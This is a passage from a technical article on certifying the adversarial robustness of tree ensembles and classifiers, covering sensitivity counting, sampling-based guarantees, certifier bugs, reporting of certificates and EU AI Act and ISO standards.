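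The running time grows with the number of pairs of boxes, so it rises steeply with the size of the ensemble. The LSAC run without a threshold came close to the time limit with only 50 trees of depth 3. The ijcnn1 classifier, with 60 trees of depth 8, is probably far too large to get an exact answer for. Larger models would not have been much more accurate on these five datasets, according to Zhao and colleagues, so the tool may still be useful for similar tasks.

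### How XCount describes cells

XCount works with cells regardless of their size. It represents each cell as a row of zeros and ones, with one digit for each threshold in the ensemble, like the comparison variables in the MILP model. If the three comparisons are x1 ≤ 4, x1 ≤ 7 and x2 ≤ 5, the cell with score −3 is 111 and the cell with score 4.5 is 000.

The user names one or more features and sets two limits, d and G. A cell counts as sensitive to these features if some other cell

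- has the same digits for all other features,
- differs in at most d digits, and
- has a score that differs by more than G.

This definition does not require the decision to change. With d = 1 and G = 1, all six cells of the small ensemble are sensitive to x2 because crossing x2 = 5 always changes the score by 2, even though x2 can never change the decision. With G = 2, no cell is sensitive to x2. XCount measures distance by the number of thresholds crossed, so moving x1 from 0 to 4.1 counts as the same distance as moving it from 3.9 to 4.1.

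All of XCount's published results therefore concern sensitivity rather than robustness within an ε. A high count may reflect many jumps in the score far from any decision boundary.

### Splitting the problem and merging the counts

XCount turns each tree into an algebraic decision diagram, a graph that tests one digit at a time in a fixed order and ends in a number. The diagram stores identical parts only once, which can make it much smaller than a full table. Diagrams can be added and subtracted like numbers, so in principle a program could add up all the trees, subtract a second copy with different values for the chosen feature, and count the cells where the difference is large enough. But for bigger ensembles, the diagram for the whole sum takes up too much memory.

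XCount avoids this by fixing the chosen feature to two intervals at a time. In the small ensemble, x1 has a left, a middle and a right interval. With d = 1, the pairs to compare are left with middle and middle with right. For the first pair, tree 1 contributes a difference of 3.5 and the other trees contribute nothing, so the total is 3.5 whatever the value of x2. XCount subtracts the two versions of each tree before summing, so trees that do not test the chosen feature cancel, as in Varshney and colleagues' shorter constraint.

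The remaining difficulty is that the same cell can appear in several subproblems. With G = 1, the left-middle and middle-right pairs each give four sensitive cells, but the ensemble has only six cells, because the two middle ones belong to both pairs. Listing all the cells to remove duplicates is impossible when there are trillions of them.

XCount therefore estimates the size of the union from a random sample. It starts with an empty sample and a sampling rate of 1, and handles each subproblem as follows:

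1. It counts the solutions of the subproblem exactly, using the diagram.
2. It removes from the sample any cell that also belongs to this subproblem.
3. It draws new cells from the subproblem at the current rate.
4. If the sample would grow beyond a fixed limit, it halves the rate and discards each stored cell with probability one half.

Because of the second step, only the last subproblem containing a cell determines how often that cell appears in the sample, so overlaps do not inflate the total. At the end, XCount divides the sample size by the sampling rate. A sample of 5,000 cells at a rate of 1/1,024 gives an estimate of about 5.1 million cells.

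The user chooses a relative error and a confidence level. In the experiments, the estimate had to be within 10 percent of the true count with at least 90 percent probability, which limits the sample to about 6,600 cells. Naik and colleagues prove that the method meets such requirements, but at these settings the proof holds only for true counts above about 1,600. The published algorithm draws a random number of cells even at a sampling rate of 1. With a true count of 100, its estimate would therefore fall outside the 10 percent margin nearly 30 percent of the time, so an exact counter is safer for small counts.

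Naik and colleagues give the example of a regulator who allows a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1 percent of the input space. If the estimate were 0.85 percent, the true share would be at most 0.94 percent with 90 percent confidence, so the model would pass. An estimate of 0.95 percent would not settle whether it passes. However, these would be percentages of cells, not of the input space, let alone of applicants.

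### XCount's results and failures

Naik and colleagues tested XCount on 3,194 instances from ten datasets. The ensembles had 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, and for each ensemble they tested up to eight randomly chosen features, one at a time. They allowed a change across one threshold and required a score difference above 2, or above 0.05 for two datasets with very small leaf values. Each run had a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory.

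For comparison, they translated the problem into a logical formula and gave it to two general-purpose counting programs, the exact counter Ganak and the approximate counter ApproxMC. They also tried a single large decision diagram. The average times below are derived from their published averages, which count every unsolved instance as 3,600 seconds.

| Method | Instances solved | Share | Average time when solved |
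|---|---|---|---|
| XCount | 1,552 | 49% | 179 s |
| Ganak | 721 | 23% | 505 s |
| ApproxMC | 579 | 18% | 320 s |
| Single diagram | 153 | 5% | 19 s |

The single diagram looks fast because it solved only the easiest instances. XCount solved more than twice as many instances as Ganak, but failed on 1,642, just over half of the total. The main obstacle is size, as fewer than half of the runs finished on ensembles with more than 400 thresholds, and the largest ensemble had 4,597. On the Adult dataset, XCount was also slower when the required score difference was smaller.

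XCount's estimates were within 10 percent of the exact count in 99 percent of the cases where Ganak could provide one. This is better than the guarantee requires, but the comparison covers only instances that Ganak could solve. For harder instances, users have to rely on the proof of the guarantee.

In a separate test of which parts of the method matter, the full tool solved 345 of 509 Adult instances. It solved 289 with exact merging instead of sampling, and 197 without the tree-by-tree subtraction. The single-diagram approach solved 68.

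The count seems best suited to comparing versions of the same model. Naik and colleagues trained Adult models with four strengths of L1 regularisation, a penalty on large leaf values that discourages unnecessary splits. Accuracy hardly changed, but the number of sensitive cells tended to fall as the penalty increased. To make the counts comparable, they divided the input space into cells at the thresholds of all four versions. Otherwise a model with fewer thresholds would have had fewer cells, whether or not it was less sensitive.

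### Why neither figure is a probability

An operator may want to know the probability that the next input will be non-robust. Volume gives this probability only if all inputs in the domain are equally likely, and the cell count gives it only if all cells are equally likely and every input in an affected cell is non-robust. Real inputs rarely meet either condition. A random point in the domain of the Adult dataset may well describe someone as unlikely as the 86-year-old in Varshney and colleagues' violating pair.

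Of the 100 training inputs from the section on sensitivity, 50 are in the cell with score −3, 10 are in the cell with score 0.5 and 40 are in the cell with score 4.5. If the inputs are spread evenly within each cell, the expected number in the non-robust strip is 50 × 0.5/4 + 10 × 0.5/3, or about 8. But the strip could contain anywhere from none to all 60 of the inputs in the first two cells. The probability that an input is in the strip could therefore be anything from 0 to 60 percent for the same volume, cell count and number of inputs per cell.

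A data-weighted measure avoids this problem by counting how many representative inputs are non-robust. It is the usual test-set figure, so it has the weaknesses already described, including its dependence on the sample. Given BoxQTE's list of non-robust regions, one can calculate it by checking which inputs fall inside a region, without further solver calls, and can reuse the list when the data change.

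Even an exact data-weighted probability is a weak guide if an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose 0.1 percent of ordinary inputs are non-robust. An attacker who knows where these inputs lie can submit one every time. An attacker who knows nothing about the model and tries 1,000 ordinary inputs has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, and can then reuse it.

For such an attacker, the location of the non-robust region matters more than its size. A tiny region that contains a cheap and profitable fraud may be more dangerous than a large one whose inputs nobody can produce. An expert can judge this from a list of regions but not from a single percentage.

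### Guarantees from random samples

Sampling can give a measure that is weighted by the data distribution and has a formal guarantee. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Peter Blohm and three co-authors draw inputs independently from the data distribution. For each input, they record the model's confidence and the distance to the nearest input with a different class, which they get from a local verifier or an attack. Because they use only these two numbers for each input, the required sample size does not depend on the number of features or the type of model.

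The user chooses three small numbers: η, q and δ. The first, η, limits the probability of meeting an input that is both confident and non-robust. The second, q, is the smallest share of inputs that a claim has to cover, and δ is the risk that the whole guarantee is wrong. Now take any distance ρ and confidence threshold κ for which the sample contains no counterexample, meaning no input with confidence of at least κ and a distance below ρ. If the sample also contains enough inputs above κ, then

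P(distance < ρ, given confidence ≥ κ) < η/q.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all such pairs of ρ and κ at once, so the user can choose the pair after seeing the results.

| η | q | δ | Sample size | Bound on the non-robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 989,534 | 1% |
| 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 31,635 | 5% |

For a single pair (ρ, κ) fixed in advance, about 46,000 inputs without a counterexample would be enough for η = 0.0001. Covering all pairs at once takes about 20 times as many.

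Being able to choose a threshold would help little for the small ensemble. If the data are spread evenly over the square, some sampled inputs in the cell with score −3 will lie very close to the line x1 = 4. Then, as with the exact confidence condition, only the cell with score 4.5 gets a useful guarantee, for distances up to 3.

Blohm and colleagues ran their method 230 times on 40 neural networks that classify images. In 211 runs, the results on separate test images were consistent with the guarantee. They attribute many of the 19 failures to their sampling method. Because their supply of real images was limited, they added random noise to existing ones, which gives a slightly different distribution.

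Their own theory shows how much this can matter. Let Λ be the total variation distance between the sampled and the real distribution, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The bound then becomes

(η + Λ)/(q − Λ).

With the settings in the first row of the table, a Λ of only 0.001 raises the bound from 1 percent to about 12 percent. At 0.01, there is no bound. Since nobody knows the exact distribution of future inputs, the 1 percent figure is reliable only if there is good reason to think the sample represents them very closely.

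The guarantee also depends on how the distance is measured. An attack gives only an upper bound on the distance, so a guarantee based on an attack bounds only how often that attack succeeds within ρ. The million-input runs all used an attack. The runs with 31,635 inputs used a verifier that proves a safe distance. They took about four hours for a network with 1.7 million parameters.

Two related methods change what is sampled or measured. *Probabilistic Global Robustness Verification of Arbitrary Supervised Machine Learning Models* bounds the probability that a random change to a random input alters the decision. In the small ensemble, if the input and the change are both uniform and the change is at most 0.5 per feature, this probability is 2.5 percent. That is a quarter of the non-robust area, because most random changes to inputs inside the strip do not cross the line. The measure suits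 random noise but understates what a deliberate attacker can do. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) draws its inputs from a program that generates data. It carefully estimates the risk at only some of these inputs and predicts the rest with a linear model, so the result also depends on how accurate those predictions are.

Blohm and colleagues tested only neural networks, but their theory also applies to tree ensembles because it requires just a confidence and a local distance for each input. The running time depends on the local verifier. Chen and colleagues' approximate method took 12.6 seconds per image on a 200-tree model. At that speed, checking 31,635 inputs would take about four and a half days on one machine, while exact MILP checks of ten minutes each would take about 220 days. The checks are independent, so they can be split across many machines.

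## Reporting a certificate to the people who use the model

The people who act on a robustness result often did not run the verifier. A loan officer or a security analyst may see only one sentence about it in the model's documentation. If that sentence leaves out a condition of the proof, the reader may trust a decision that a small change to the input would flip, even though the proof is valid.

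### A complete certificate

For ε up to 3, the small ensemble's smallest valid confidence threshold is 3, because (4, 5) scores −3 and lies right next to the class boundary. A full certificate for that claim could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 1 of the three-tree ensemble, with no preprocessing |
| Original inputs | x1 and x2 each from 0 to 10, no missing values |
| Changed inputs | Any two numbers within the budget, even outside the square |
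| Distance and budget | L∞: each feature may change by up to 3, in its own units |
| Property | The predicted class stays the same |
| Confidence threshold | Absolute score above 3 at the original input; none at the changed input |
| Coverage | 15 percent of the square: 25 percent of class 1's area, none of class 0's |
| Verdict | Proved |
| Solver and time limit | None; comparison of all six cells by hand |

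A reader can check this proof by hand. If the score is above 3, x1 must be above 7, so a change of up to 3 leaves x1 above 4, where every input belongs to class 1. Changed inputs are allowed to leave the square because all the thresholds lie inside it.

For a large model, the last row should give the solver's name, its version, the time limit and the answer it returned. The first row should identify the exact model file, for instance by a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes whenever the file does), because even slight retraining can invalidate the proof. If retraining moved tree 1's threshold from 4 to 4.2, an attacker could lower x1 from 7.1 to 4.1 and change the score from 4.5 to −1.

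A coverage figure should state what it is a percentage of. In the earlier example, coverage is 15 percent by area but 40 percent by training inputs, because 40 of the 100 inputs lie in the covered cell. Coverage should also be reported for each class. If class 1 means malware, an attacker cannot disguise a file that scores above 3 by changing its features within the budget. But a file that the model classifies as harmless has no guarantee, and it may be malware that somebody has already altered.

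### A summary that misleads

Without its confidence threshold, this certificate would read "The model has certified robustness against changes of up to 3." That is false wherever x1 is above 1 and at most 7, which is 60 percent of the square. At (5, 3), for example, lowering x1 by 1 flips the decision. Including the threshold makes the sentence true, but a reader also needs the coverage to learn how few inputs it applies to.

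If the report leaves out the distance, a reader could also take "changes of up to 3" to mean that an attacker may rewrite up to three features. But rewriting x1 alone can flip any decision.

A better short version would be: "If the score is above 3, changing each feature by up to 3 cannot alter the class. This guarantee covers 15 percent of the input square and no class 0 decisions."

### What users usually receive

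Full certificates of this kind are longer than the results that verification tools normally produce. Each of the common formats supports a different decision.

| Format | Example for the small ensemble | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy on a test set | Depends on the test inputs and their correct classes | Which of several models to choose |
| Curve over ε | Stable on 90% of the square at ε = 0.5, 80% at 1 and 40% at 3 | Whether a model tolerates the changes its user expects |
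| Verdict with a violating pair | At ε = 1, (4, 3) and (5, 3) get different classes | Whether to reject the model, repair it or narrow the claim |
| Bound with a time-out | Changes of up to 0.5 can raise the score by at least 5.5 and at most 7.5 | Whether to accept the model now or search longer |
| Certificate for one input | At (8, 3), no change below 4 alters the class | Whether to act on this decision or have a person review it |

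Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, call it verified robust accuracy. Their network was 57.7 percent accurate on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The certifier proved 46.12 percent of the network's decisions robust, but only 35.95 percent were both proved robust and correct. For about 10 percent of the images, the network's answer was proved robust but wrong. A supplier could truthfully quote 46 percent as "certified", but a buyer could easily mistake that figure for accuracy under attack.

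A curve over ε helps a user who knows the likely size of a change, such as sensor error. The curve's shape depends on the type of certificate. The share of the square on which the small ensemble is stable falls steadily as ε grows, while the coverage of its confidence certificate stays at 15 percent up to ε = 3 and then drops to zero.

A violating pair can help a developer correct the model. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Krishna Kumar uses counterexamples to decide which constraint to add, retrains the model, and then verifies it again in case other violations remain.

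Certificates for single inputs can be computed quickly enough to issue with every decision. Tobler and colleagues' certifier takes about 8 milliseconds per output, whatever the size of the network, after a longer calculation once per model. For the small ensemble's confidence certificate, the program only has to compare the score with 3. It should also check that the input lies in the stated domain and has no missing values.

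### Why a time-out is not a pass

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), on formal methods for neural networks, distinguishes three verification results: a proof, a counterexample and an inconclusive result. If a solver reaches its time limit without finding a violating pair, the result is inconclusive, because a pair may still exist in the part of the input space it has not searched.

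Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 test inputs, proves 900 robust, finds flips for 40 and runs out of time on 60. The robust share is between 90 and 96 percent. Reporting 96 percent would count the 60 unknown results as passes. It would also let a tester raise the score by shortening the time limit, since with a limit of zero seconds the verifier would find no flips and every model would score 100 percent.

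Checking a global property usually takes a single query, so if the solver times out, the whole claim remains undecided unless the solver has returned a useful bound or finished parts of the domain. In those cases, the report should give the bound or list the finished parts.

In *CERBO*, Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026) followed the cautious rule. They studied recourse, meaning a manageable change that would reverse a model's rejection of a person. An exact solver checked 35,009 rejected people with a limit of 20 seconds each. It timed out on one, and the researchers counted that person as having no recourse.

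The opposite mistake is to read "not certified" as "not robust". In the same study, the exact solver found recourse for 79 percent of the people rejected by CERBO's models, but the fast certifier proved it for only 57 percent. A robustness report should keep "violated" and "not proved" in separate columns.

### Why ε needs units

Developers often rescale features before training, and ε then refers to the rescaled values. If a program divides both features of the small ensemble by 10, the budget of 3 becomes 0.3. A user who applies 0.3 to the original values would underestimate the guarantee tenfold, and one who applies 3 to the rescaled values would overestimate it tenfold.

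With several features the confusion gets worse, because one number stands for different changes. For the observed feature ranges in Kumar's Christchurch data, ε = 0.1 has these two meanings:

| Feature | ε = 0.1 after scaling each range to 0–1 | ε = 0.1 in the original units |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwater depth | 0.57 m | 0.1 m |
| Distance to a free face | 329 m | 100 m |
| Slope | 1.09 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
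| Peak ground acceleration | 0.024 g | 0.1 g |

The certificate in original units allows smaller changes to the first three features but a much larger change to shaking, for which 0.1 g is more than 40 percent of the range, so neither certificate implies the other. A report should therefore list the permitted change for each feature in units its readers use. It should also give the scaling constants, because recalculating them from new data changes the meaning of ε even when its value stays the same.

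Hossain and colleagues ran into a related problem with percentiles. They measured the effort of a change by how far it moves a person through the distribution of a feature, with a budget of 0.2. One way of estimating percentiles smooths the distribution, which hides that many people share exactly the same value. With this smoothing, raising capital gains from 0 to 1 in the Adult census data counted as an effort of only 0.0003. CERBO's models appeared to give 99.9 percent of people a favourable decision or a way to get one within the budget. The researchers marked this figure as an artefact and did not count it as a gain. In their other experiments, they used percentiles that preserve repeated values.

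### A valid proof about the wrong program

A verifier normally works on a formula or a converted copy of the model. If that version differs from the program that makes the decisions, the certificate can be false even when the proof is correct. The small ensemble shows several ways this can happen.

**Conversion.** Suppose the deployed program also adds −1 to every score, and the converter drops this constant. The verifier then proves the certificate above for the converted copy, but the deployed program violates it. In the deployed program, (7.5, 5.5) scores 3.5, above the threshold. Moving it to (5, 4) lowers the score to −0.5 and flips the class. Comparing the two programs' scores on any input would reveal the error, but comparing their classes on a few inputs could miss it, because the classes differ in only one of the six cells.

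The small ensemble sends an input left if its value is at most the threshold, whereas Kumar's formulas send it left only if the value is below the threshold. Few inputs lie exactly on a threshold when a feature has many decimal places, but many can when it takes only whole numbers. If a converter replaces "at most 4" with "below 4", the copy puts (4, 3) in class 1, while the deployed program puts it in class 0. When x1 and x2 are whole numbers, the verifier would then prove that (5, 3) is robust at ε = 1, which is false for the deployed program.

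**Rounding.** Computers store most decimal fractions approximately. The 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, slightly above the closest 64-bit number. A program that rounds an input of 0.1 to 32 bits and compares it with a 64-bit threshold of 0.1 sends the input right, while a program that uses 64 bits throughout sends it left. The two programs may then add up entirely different leaf values.

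The proof covers only numerical inputs, so the certificate does not apply when a feature value is missing. If x1 is missing and both trees that test it send missing values to the right branch, an input with x2 = 6 scores 4.5. A program that checks only the score would attach the certificate to this decision, even though the complete input scores −1 if the true x1 is 2.

**Preprocessing.** Suppose a program rounds a measurement to a whole number before the model receives it. A change from 3.49 to 3.51 then becomes a change from 3 to 4. A budget of 0.5 on the model's input would allow no change, while a budget of 0.5 on the measurement could change the input by 1. The certificate therefore has to specify where in the program the budget applies.

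### A certifier with a verified program

The verifier's code can also be wrong. Leino and colleagues' published program for abstaining neural networks certifies an output when no permitted change to the input could close its lead over the others. Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make the program certify decisions that an attacker could flip.

One bug made the program calculate too low a Lipschitz constant for networks with very small weights. The program repeatedly applies a layer of the network to a list of numbers and rescales the result to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, it first adds a billionth to the length, and that addition matters when the weights are very small. The researchers trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the true constants practically unchanged. The program then reported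 that 98.42 percent of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at an L2 budget of 1.58. Attacks changed the classification of 8,682 of the images it had certified as robust.

The second bug concerns ties. To find the second-highest output, the program should exclude only the highest one, but it also excludes every output tied with it. If all outputs are equal, none remain to compare, and the program certifies the decision for any budget, even though the input lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the network can find such an input by searching for one that makes every output zero.

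The third problem was rounding. With weights of around 10^−38, close to the smallest that 32-bit arithmetic normally handles, the calculated constant became zero, and the program then certified everything.

Tobler and colleagues reported the two bugs to the developers and wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. Their certifier calculates with exact fractions. It also estimates the Lipschitz constant from above, so stopping the calculation early makes the result more cautious. The older method approaches the constant from below, so it can overstate the model's robustness even without a bug.

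The added safety barely reduced the share of decisions certified. For a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, the new certifier proved 95.74 percent of the test decisions robust at an L2 budget of 0.3, compared with 95.76 percent for the old program. Calculating the constants took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one. The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts. It also treats the network's arithmetic as exact, although a deployed network rounds.

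The Lipschitz calculation does not work for tree ensembles because their scores jump, but the lesson about ties matters even more for them. A neural network's outputs usually tie only on a thin surface, whereas in a forest of ten trees that decides by majority vote, a five-to-five tie fills a whole cell. If the verifier and the deployed program break ties differently, the proof assigns the wrong class to every input in that cell.

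The design also carries over. Proving a large solver correct would be a huge task, so Tobler and colleagues verified a small program that checks results. For trees, a solver could return a list of boxes with bounds on their scores, and a small checker could confirm that the boxes fill the domain and that the bounds hold. The small ensemble's certificate needs three boxes:

- Where x1 is at most 7, no absolute score exceeds 3, so the certificate makes no claim.
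- Where x1 is above 7 and x2 is at most 5, the score is 2.5, so it makes no claim there either.
- Where x1 is above 7 and x2 is above 5, every permitted change leads to a score of at least 0.5.

The altered digit classifier also shows that a supplier can build a model to exploit a fault in a known verifier, so a buyer should run the verification again, preferably with another tool.

### Checking a converted model against the original

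CERBO includes a certifier for recourse that also works on models from XGBoost and LightGBM. It goes through the trees one at a time, chooses a branch that the person can reach within the remaining budget, and narrows a box to the inputs on that branch. It adds the lowest value still possible from each tree. If the total is positive, every change within the budget that leads into the box reverses the rejection.

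Suppose the small ensemble rejects a person at (3, 4), with a score of −3, and the person can change the two features by a total of at most 2. For tree 1, the certifier chooses the branch with x1 above 4, which uses just over 1 of the allowed change and contributes 1.5. The remaining change is too small to raise x2 above 5 or x1 above 7, so trees 2 and 3 contribute −1 and 0. The new score is 0.5, so the certifier can certify that raising x1 to 4.1 is enough to reverse the rejection.

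The order of the trees can affect the result. If tree 2 came first, the certifier would use just over 1 of the allowed change to raise x2 above 5. Too little would remain to raise x1 above 4, and the total would be 1 − 2 + 0 = −1. The certifier would report "not certified", although the same person still has recourse.

Hossain and colleagues converted XGBoost and LightGBM models with up to 1,000 trees into their certifier's format. In 120 runs on six datasets, the converted models made the same decisions as the original libraries on every test input. The researchers also checked every certificate against the original model, and all of them held. Certification took a median of 7.8 milliseconds per person.

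This is good evidence that the conversion worked, but the same check would establish less for a robustness certificate. Recourse requires only one change that works, so running the original model on the proposed input confirms it. No single run can confirm robustness, because every permitted change must leave the decision the same. Matching decisions on test inputs also don't show what happens in cells that contain no test inputs.

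Tree ensembles allow a more thorough comparison because each model is a finite list of thresholds, branches and leaf values. An ensemble with 60 trees of depth 8 has at most 15,360 leaves, and a program can compare all of them with the original. Tests should then include inputs exactly on thresholds, inputs with missing values and raw records that go through the full preprocessing. If the certificate has a confidence threshold, the tests should compare scores as well as decisions.

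Hossain and colleagues also guarantee that at least a chosen share of rejected people has recourse, by calculating a lower bound on that share from a separate sample of people. The guarantee assumes that future applicants come from the same population. The researchers point out that it does not ensure recourse for every rejected person or equal recourse across groups. A report should make this clear, because readers might take "recourse for 70 percent" as a statement about their own case.

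### Legal and technical standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, in its 2024 text, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no distance or perturbation budget and prescribes no method of proof, so it does not require a global certificate.

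The Act classifies systems by what people use them for, so a tree ensemble for credit scoring, for example, can be a high-risk system.

The duties do not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, written while the change was still a proposal, lists Article 15 among the duties with new dates. The final amendment is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates:

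- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that fall under the product laws in Annex I.

An Annex III system on the market before its compliance date has to comply only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Orrick also reports that the Commission must request unified technical standards covering both the AI Act and existing product laws. These standards could set more specific requirements for robustness evidence.

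ISO/IEC 24029-2 is more technical but covers only neural networks, not tree ensembles. It provides a method for proving robustness and describes both local and global properties. ISO/IEC notes that developers verify local properties more often because they are easier to specify. Global properties are more practical where each feature has a clear meaning, as in systems that prevent aircraft collisions. Features in the tabular data that tree ensembles usually handle often have clear meanings too.

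Developers of tree ensembles can still follow the standard's reporting rules. A stability criterion must define at least the input domain, the output values and the expected property. Two models are comparable only if they perform the same task and the criterion covers the same domain and proves the same objective for both. Under that rule, certificates with κ = 3 and κ = 2.5 would not show which of two ensembles is more robust, even if both covered the same share of inputs.
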